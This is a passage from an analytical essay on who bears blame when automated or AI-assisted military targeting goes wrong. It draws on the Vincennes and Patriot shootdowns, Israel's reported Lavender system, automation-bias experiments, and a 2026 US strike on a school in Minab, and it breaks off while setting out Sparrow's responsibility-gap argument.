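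The crew's error began when they entered the airliner in the system as an F-14. A sailor had used a separate device to query the aircraft's transponder and briefly picked up a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The device did not follow the airliner. Unless the operator moved its range setting by hand, it kept receiving signals from the area around Bandar Abbas airport, which the Iranian air force also used. Investigators thought the signal could plausibly have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

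Shortly before the captain fired, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting, and by some accounts yelling, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have seen the same reading on the console in front of him, but he did not look, and he told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain did not normally read his own console, and the large shared screens could not show altitude in real time. A medical team suggested that the sailor's error might be "scenario fulfillment", in which someone certain of what is happening rejects information that does not fit.

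Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision. He had the authority to refuse and had already used it once. His adviser had recommended firing when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he held off because it was emitting no military radar signals.

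The crew's error differed from automation bias in the usual sense, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, because they would have done better to believe the radar. But the F-14 label had a similar effect. It was entered in the system on the basis of one doubtful signal, and people with accurate data in front of them then treated it as a fact. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently, so their agreement may not have been separate evidence.

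The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether to censure the adviser. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal and issued the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one piece of information would have been decisive and argued that nobody in the heat of battle can double-check everything colleagues report. Crowe recommended dropping the censure, and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, no one in the Navy would be disciplined.

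Crowe is right that a captain cannot check everything. But the adviser could have checked the report with a glance at his own console, and evaluating such reports was his job. Crist also noted that the captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced one in that officer's old post and removed a second check on the information.

Crowe defended the equipment as well. He wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. But he also recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screen whether a contact was climbing or descending. If the system worked as designed but the captain could not see the altitude on his main display, the design was part of the problem.

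### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries fired on two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew after the software misidentified the planes. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

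The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that its pilot and navigator both died. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its rules for self-defence, and that the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers radio queries from friendly forces, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally, so they probably did not know it had failed. It also reports that investigators suspected a power failure and named the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and the Patriot crews' training as key factors.

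Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties. The Board explains that designers had built a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks, and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. But allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot radars in the millions, so even a much lower error rate could be deadly.

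As with the launcher detector, the risk depended heavily on how many harmless objects were nearby, and an operator at one battery had few ways to find out. The Board describes a battery as "very much alone", with weak links to other air-defence systems and sometimes even to its own battalion. The Tornado's transponder sent no signal, so the operator lacked the one independent check that might have shown the software was wrong.

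The Army knew that identification was unreliable. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which reported that crews in past exercises could positively identify too few aircraft. The briefing recommended running the system manually. The Board, which had seen the same weakness in many training exercises, was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

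A crew member at the battery could perhaps have doubted the classification. But the Army had taught the crew to trust the software, and their superiors had known for some time that the backup was poor. Placing most of the blame on the crew member would be hard to justify.

### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's reported use of a system called Lavender is much harder to assess, because the military disputes the central facts. +972 Magazine describes software that uses surveillance data to score almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a militant. It learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looked for people with similar characteristics, such as communication patterns. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

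The officers said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and checking dozens a day. The check was only to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The expected harm to civilians was assessed afterwards.

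That check could catch very few of the errors that the officers described. A common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother, who would pass the check because he was also male. Other wrongly marked people included relatives of militants, police, civil defence workers, and men who happened to share a militant's name and nickname. B. and his colleagues knew that one in ten of the people marked was marked wrongly, but they had no information to tell them which.

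If 10% of 37,000 selections were wrong, the system had marked about 3,700 people in error. The real figure could be higher or lower. The number of people marked changed with the threshold, and B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which would normally raise the error rate. The 90% is also ambiguous, because affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza, is not the same as membership of its armed wing. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said that they had trained it partly on data from employees of Hamas's internal security ministry. The total also does not show how many of the marked people the air force attacked.

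An army with that many names has an obvious reason to cut the checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 people in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, which is a reasonable time to spend on a decision to kill someone, the work would take 4,625 shifts. One of the magazine's sources argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so the military has to accept the errors. B. trusted the statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point about human judgement, but it supports using software alongside a check, not dropping the check. A factory can accept a batch with a known share of faulty parts because it can replace them later, but a mistaken killing can't be undone. Attackers have to do what is feasible to verify each target, and an average over several hundred other people is weak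 evidence about the man in a particular house.

The IDF (2024), Israel's armed forces, rejects this account in a statement last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets. Under the IDF's procedures, no one may rely on the database alone. An analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

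Much of this reply concerns what the rules require, whereas the officers described what people did. Both accounts could be partly true if superiors relaxed or ignored the rules during the first weeks, but they conflict on whether officers had to examine the evidence for each target. Figures for how long analysts spend on a suggestion and how many they reject would help settle this, but the IDF gives none. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them, but finds that the evidence suggests the tools served speed more than accuracy. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who go further and argue that such systems, as reported, exist to expand the set of targets, not to refine it.

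In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions and argued that any problems came from people setting the wrong rules, not from machines malfunctioning. The officers' account fits his argument quite well. By their account, Lavender made roughly the errors the military expected, and people chose the threshold, the 20-second check and the policy of bombing junior militants at home. Two of them said commanders had also allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF says its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike.

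### Experiments on automation bias

The three cases show what can go wrong, but not how often people defer to software or why. Experiments can test the causes by varying one thing at a time, though most of the older ones used fairly small American samples and few involved military tasks.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with some or all of the identifying features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion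 was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. Few people would change an answer that an adviser has just confirmed, so nearly all of these changes presumably followed a disagreement. If correct and incorrect suggestions were equally common, as the design implies, the adviser disagreed with the respondent about half the time. Respondents therefore gave way in nearly half of the disagreements, although the adviser was no more accurate than chance. They were not much more accurate themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice.

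The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after an algorithm's suggestion. With other factors held constant, they did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course such as the eight-hour Maven course could make some of them trust algorithms more without improving their judgment.

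Changing an answer is sometimes the right choice. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, about half of the relevant changes after an algorithm's suggestion were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew a lot. This suggests that knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people with programming experience may differ in other ways that matter.

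The randomized factors had small effects. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate at which respondents switched answers by 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. All the variables in the models together explained at most about 2% of the variation in switching. Ability seemed to matter more. Respondents who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after an algorithm's suggestion 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

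Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary citizens by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The practice scores are one reason to doubt this, because a trained operator should do much better. An operator is also under orders, may be under fire, and could kill someone by mistake, none of which was true of the survey participants.

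The experiment probably makes people look more independent than they would be at a real console. Respondents gave an answer before they saw the suggestion, so accepting it meant admitting a mistake. An operator who reviews a software proposal sees the label first and may never form a separate opinion. Designers could follow the experiment's order and show the picture without the label until the operator has recorded a judgement. This would take longer, but it would bring the human check much closer to an independent one.

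### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who work with automated systems can end up protecting the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the whole system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened. This preserves the reputations of the system and the people who designed and managed it.

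Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and drained the cooling water, and operators who believed there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for some water levels, and the operators had to infer them from another tank, which stayed full throughout. For weeks, managers had also tolerated the clogged pipe that started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse but objects to explaining the accident by their actions alone.

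The Vincennes case fits this pattern only in part. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the crew and not on Aegis, as Elish would predict. Yet the one formal censure did not last, and the adviser who received it could have found the correct altitude. The Patriot inquiries fit even less well, since the official findings gave considerable weight to doctrine, training and software design. Accounts of an accident risk treating the operator as a crumple zone, but a thorough investigation can avoid this.

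Lavender could produce a clearer example. According to the IDF's statement, an analyst's independent judgement is central to the process. Suppose the officers' account is accurate and an inquiry one day examines a wrongful strike. Investigators could find that an analyst approved the target in 20 seconds, in breach of the written procedure, and look no further. The superiors who told analysts to skip the procedure and shouted at them for more targets would have a document that appeared to clear them.

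Many people will feel that this lets the analyst off too lightly. Approving a target means vouching for it, and an analyst who does so without looking misleads everyone who relies on the approval. The analyst could have refused, or at least asked for the evidence. B. knew that about one target in ten was wrong and told the magazine that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Unlike the Three Mile Island operators Elish describes, who acted on false readings, B. by his own account fully understood the situation.

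This objection is right about people who knew their check was ineffective, because even if they had no power to improve it, they knew what their approval would lead to. It is much weaker against someone who sincerely tried to check but lacked the means. In the Patriot case, the Army had trained operators to trust the software and had not given them a reliable way to test it, so blaming them for trusting it would mean blaming them for following their training.

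Operators may also be too ready to blame themselves. Horowitz and Kahn cite 2022 work by Chong and colleagues, which found that people often take the blame for mistakes and then keep relying on an AI that performs badly. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos 2026) describes a 2009 incident in Afghanistan that involved no AI. Ramos's snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, radio intercepts seemed to confirm it, and he authorized his Rangers to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. That was admirable, but a commander who looked no further would not learn why several sources had been wrong at once. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting it decide.

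Better training and displays would reduce wrongful approvals and affect who deserves the blame for the rest. After the Vincennes shootdown, Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The Defense Science Board wanted new Patriot software, displays and training. None of this proves that such changes work, and Horowitz and Kahn's results on AI knowledge are only suggestive. But putting altitude on the main screen is cheap, and a force that knows of such a fix and does not make it bears much of the responsibility for the next error. An operator who has good displays and training, and enough time to use them, has less excuse for a wrongful approval.

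In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) doubt that close control over each machine action is the right aim. They would rather have people command autonomous systems somewhat as officers command subordinates, setting the purpose and limits and leaving room for initiative. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, trust depends on competence at the assigned task. The Patriot was competent against ballistic missiles but much less so when many friendly aircraft were flying nearby, and its crews had learned to trust it in both situations. Commanding such a system well would still require someone to know the conditions in which it performs poorly.

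Investigators can often tell a careless operator from an unsupported one if they have the right records. Suppose the reviewer who let 176 false alerts through had a minute for each, a second source of images and a supervisor who accepted rejections, but usually clicked "approve" after five seconds. The reviewer then deserves most of the blame for those approvals. If the reviewer instead used the whole minute every time, had only the detector's own picture and had twice asked for better images, most of the blame belongs to whoever refused the requests.

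## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The people who prepared the strike apparently mistook the building for part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. A US intelligence analyst had noticed seven years earlier that it looked like a school.

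The strike took place on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that staff phoned parents to fetch their children after bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered two younger relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes after driving off with his son, the man heard the explosions. An earlier article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the strike at around 10:45.

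Counts of the dead run from 156 to about 180. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed, with a maximum of 168, and 95 wounded. Its minimum is the firmest number because it has names for all 157, including 123 children aged 13 or under. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156. Iranian officials have said more than 175. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen, attributes to Iranian state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults, but the Associated Press gives 168 as the state media's figure for everyone killed, so one of the two has probably misread it.

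### What officials have said on the record

The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts agree on the main points, though any of these officials may have had reasons to steer blame towards another office.

US officials have publicly conceded very little. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command (CENTCOM) ran the war, told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise-missile base. According to Airwars, as of June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard's base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said on 24 June, "I don’t think it was us". In July he said that old intelligence or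 a mistake by US forces was a possible cause. The physical evidence is clearer. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and The New York Times (2026) notes that no other country in the war uses Tomahawks.

The only official findings on the strike so far come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the city of Lamerd. CENTCOM denies responsibility for the Lamerd attack. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission interviewed 73 people for its report on Iran, and Washington did not answer its requests for information. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which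 rules out a stray missile or incidental damage from bombing the base.

Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the US had intentionally targeted a school building. That wording is easy to misread as an accusation of deliberately attacking children, but the mission's charge was an indiscriminate attack. An attacker can intend to hit a building without knowing what is inside. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry also think the missiles landed where CENTCOM aimed them, but they say the people aiming believed the building was military. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case for an indiscriminate attack.

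### How the school stayed on the target list

The building was originally part of the naval base. The New York Times found from satellite images that the Iranians had fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. They also removed the watchtowers nearby, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation from September that dates the finished walls to 2017 and describes playground markings visible in a 2018 image. The school also had a website.

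US records still listed the school as a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, sent CENTCOM a target code that marked the building as military, and CENTCOM officers used the agency's data to create the strike coordinates. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which was more concerned with Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

The official target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. The database's replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing defects in 2020, so the DIA's leaders had good reason to know that entries could be badly out of date. They could have had analysts recheck the oldest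 entries first, starting with sites near homes and public streets.

In 2019 an analyst noted in a digital intelligence tool that the Minab site appeared to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The tool had no link to the official database, and the people who develop targets apparently never saw the note. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting the database. A July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) repeats these reports with the caution "if accurate", and an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account.

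On this evidence it is hard to blame the analyst much. A call to whoever maintained the official database might have fixed the entry, but the analyst may not have known that the note would not reach that database. Senator Kaine, who had signed the joint letter, later wrote his own asking the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target (Kaine, 2026). If there were none, the managers who left the two systems unconnected deserve more of the blame than the analyst, who entered the correct information in the wrong system.

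The later reviewers have less of an excuse. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly when the analyst recognized the school and after the Iranians had built the walls and painted the playground. Newer pictures would have helped, but someone looking closely at the old ones could already have had doubts.

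*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) is more lenient, arguing that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones had little reason to question the label. But brightly painted walls and a separate public entrance should have prompted someone to question it, even though a sports field alone proves little, since bases have them too.

### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

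Until 2025 the Pentagon also had staff whose job was to prevent this kind of error. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) says that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after adopting a plan in 2022. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut most of the posts. According to Bloomberg, fewer than 20 people remained across the department, CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike.

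Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites.

Hegseth almost certainly knew what these people did, because the centre existed at the direction of Congress. He could have kept ten people at CENTCOM for a tiny fraction of the cost of the war, and he bears responsibility for removing the check. It is less certain that the check would have saved the school. Bryant says staff already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there, and the wrong entry for Minab went uncorrected for the roughly two years between the centre's creation and the cuts. Ten people working through a list of several thousand targets might or might not have reached Minab in time.

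The Pentagon's Inspector General reported in May 2026 that the department had failed to implement its civilian-harm policy, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026). The finding concerns the policy as a whole and does not establish what caused the Minab strike.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers working continuously through that day would have had about 14 minutes for each target.

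But reviewers do not have to check a target on the day of the strike. The Minab base was what planners call a deliberate target, a fixed site that staff choose well in advance. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally look at such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and the senators' letter says the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The time available for each of 1,000 targets depends on when the checking starts and how many reviewers are at work around the clock:

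| Reviewers at work | Over 24 hours | Over 48 hours | Over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| 40 | 58 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes | 13 hours 26 minutes |

Looking up a set of coordinates on a public map takes a couple of minutes. Finding a recent satellite image and comparing it with an older one might take another 20. Ten reviewers working on nothing else could therefore have done both for every target in two days.

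In practice, the reviewers would have had to judge more than whether a building was a school, and the target list was longer. RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that potential targets for the opening phase numbered in the thousands. With 3,000 targets, ten reviewers would have had less than ten minutes for each over two days. Ten is a low assumption, though, because the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts posted to the regional commands.

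Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The time available to check the target supports that view. The Minab building had been in the same place for years and the US side chose when to attack it, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had only minutes to decide because an aircraft was approaching his ship.

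There is a military case for striking many targets at once, before the enemy can move its ships and missile launchers. The case is much weaker for a building, which can't move and which planners could have left until the second or third day. Bloomberg reports that an order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February. Whoever gave the order set the pace of the campaign, and commanders who thought it too fast for proper checks could have asked for more reviewers or a shorter target list.

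### The warnings and the approval

When the DIA's information about a target is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with newer imagery, and CENTCOM officers are responsible for checking what the agency sends them. US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether CENTCOM did the vetting.

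CNN's sources make the more serious charge that senior commanders bypassed warnings of severely outdated intelligence on potential targets so that they could supply targets quickly at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to verify the information again.

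If this is right, the commanders could have known they were taking a serious risk without knowing about the school. They could have held back the targets with warnings and assigned their reviewers to check them. As an invented example, if 200 of the 1,000 targets had warnings, ten reviewers dividing them up would have had 72 minutes for each target in 24 hours.

How blame should be divided depends largely on how common the warnings were, which CNN's sources do not say. If nine in ten targets had one, a commander could have learned little from the warnings about which entries to distrust. Some of the blame would then shift back to the people who had not kept the database up to date, but approving the whole list unchecked would still be unjustified.

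The crew who launched the missiles had the least chance to prevent the deaths. Crews launch Tomahawks at coordinates that others have supplied, often from hundreds of kilometres away, and nobody at the launcher could have seen the children waiting for their parents. By contrast, the NATO pilot who steered his weapon away from a church in 1999 could see the church.

### The dispute over AI's part

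Accounts of what AI contributed changed considerably between March and September.

| Account | Main cause | AI's part | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials quoted by The New York Times, March | Old DIA data that nobody rechecked | Unlikely to have caused the error | Anonymous accounts of preliminary findings |
| Albergotti, March | Analysts who missed the school or failed to record it | Not to blame, and might have caught the error | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign |
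| Crootof, April | A badly flawed process for choosing targets | Could add speed and false confidence | A law professor's analysis of public reports |
| Bloomberg, as summarized by Erfan, September | Old intelligence, staff cuts and too little time | Personnel relied on it too much | Officials involved in the unreleased review |
| Palantir, September | Takes no responsibility for the underlying data | No evidence that its software was at fault | Company statement to Bloomberg |

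In Erfan's article on the strike, officials describe overreliance on AI as one of several failures. The Pentagon has confirmed none of this, and the headline overstates the article by saying that the Pentagon blamed AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) more accurately says that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike.

The March and September accounts conflict less than they seem to. In March, investigators were examining whether new technology had caused the mistaken targeting. It probably had not, because the false label predated Maven's use of language models and human reviewers had left it in place. The New York Times compares the error to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. Working from old maps, the CIA had wrongly identified the embassy as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency,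 and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Planners could later use Maven and Claude to turn database entries into ranked lists of strikes, as an official quoted by RSN explains. Ranking does not correct a false entry, so a school recorded as a naval building would be ranked without regard to the children in it. The Decoder writes that Claude "suggested" about 1,000 targets on the first day, but if RSN's official is right, human analysts had presumably entered many of these sites years before.

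The US might well have hit the school even without Maven. The base next door was an obvious target, and reviewers had passed the site several times in peacetime, when nobody was rushing them. But planners could hardly have prepared so many strikes so quickly by hand, and a shorter list might have left the building out or given someone time to look at it. Most likely, people made the error and failed to correct it, and software helped them act on it before anyone looked again.

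Crootof thinks the argument about AI is mostly a distraction, because the decision-making process was deeply flawed either way. The evidence about the database, the staff cuts and the bypassed warnings supports her. But nobody can discipline a process, and this one involved so many people that each can blame someone else. The DIA's leaders were responsible for the database, Hegseth for the staff cuts, and CENTCOM's commanders for approving the targets. Blaming "the Pentagon" is fair but too general, and an inquiry should be able to name the offices and people responsible.

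### Staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence

Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag the stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

Both statements could be true. If Palantir had never agreed to check the data, its software did what it was built to do while staff relied on a check that nobody was doing. Wrongly believing that a safeguard exists can be worse than knowing there is none, because people who think the software will catch an old entry have less reason to look for one.

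This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that alerts did appear and commanders bypassed them. The alerts may have existed in the target-development platform but not carried over when planners drew up lists in Maven. That would be an integration fault, which Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven would both have to explain.

Another possibility is that everyone could see the intelligence was old, and the disappointed staff had been counting on a more sophisticated warning, such as a notice that the entry contradicted recent imagery. In that case, the commanders who bypassed the simpler warning bear more responsibility. One group of sources may also be wrong. Records of what each user saw in the days before the strike would probably show which explanation is right.

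After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. Erfan argues that this amounts to fixing the gap investigators identified. The change shows that such a check was technically possible within about seven months of the strike, and investigators should ask whether anyone in the armed forces had requested it earlier. The change does not prove fault, since a company can improve a product that worked as agreed.

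They should also ask who knew what users believed about Maven. If Palantir's engineers had heard CENTCOM staff say that it would flag outdated intelligence, the engineers should have corrected them. The Pentagon's trainers had a similar duty to teach operators what the software did not check.

### The unreleased investigation

CENTCOM finished its first two rounds of damage assessment within a week, and both indicated that the US had hit the school. In a third round, DIA analysts would normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered one. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of this importance. They also said that CENTCOM had restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes.

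A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the Pentagon intended to replace the third round with a separate investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The general submitted findings in April. The official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years.

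That may explain some of the delay, but politics seems to explain the rest. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to keep the report closed until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. By early December there was still no public sign of the report or of any disciplinary action.

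The military has acted faster after earlier strikes, though not always willingly. After US forces struck a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, killing at least 42 people, the military disciplined sixteen personnel but found no war crime because they had not known they were hitting a medical facility. In 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month. The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran* notes that the Pentagon did so only after news organizations had published their own investigations, and that it first released a single page of findings.

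Cooper ordered the Minab investigation, and his command has been reviewing the report since April. If the anonymous accounts are right, the report covers staff cuts that Hegseth ordered and warnings that senior commanders bypassed, so the people deciding when to publish it have a personal stake in its findings.

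## The argument that no one can be held responsible

A full inquiry into the Minab strike could probably name several people who deserve some of the blame. Some philosophers think autonomous weapons will cause deaths for which even a perfect inquiry would find nobody to blame. They call this a responsibility gap, where blame for a harm seems warranted but no one meets the conditions for it. If they are right, better records will not help, and the only remedy may be not to use such weapons.

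### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who had worked as a programmer, introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which the Galway lecturer John Danaher calls "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (quoted in The Irish Times, 2023). The article starts from the common view that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.

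When the manufacturer of an ordinary machine tells operators in the manual what to expect from it, the manufacturer hands over both control of the machine and responsibility for its use. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover learned from ground it crossed only after landing. As with the launcher detector, programmers cannot read what a neural network has learned. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are part of how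 they work. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly blamed for what they do.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must adapt its morals and laws rather than ban them. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. That is a different complaint, because a company that escapes the consequences of its choices may still be fully responsible for those choices.

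### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against a kind of weapon. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system has registered the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to try instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

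1. Using a weapon in war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. People can justly answer for a death only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
3. The programmers of a highly autonomous weapon lack that control and foresight.
4. So does the commander who sends it into action.
5. The machine cannot answer for anything, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
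6. There are no other candidates.
7. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

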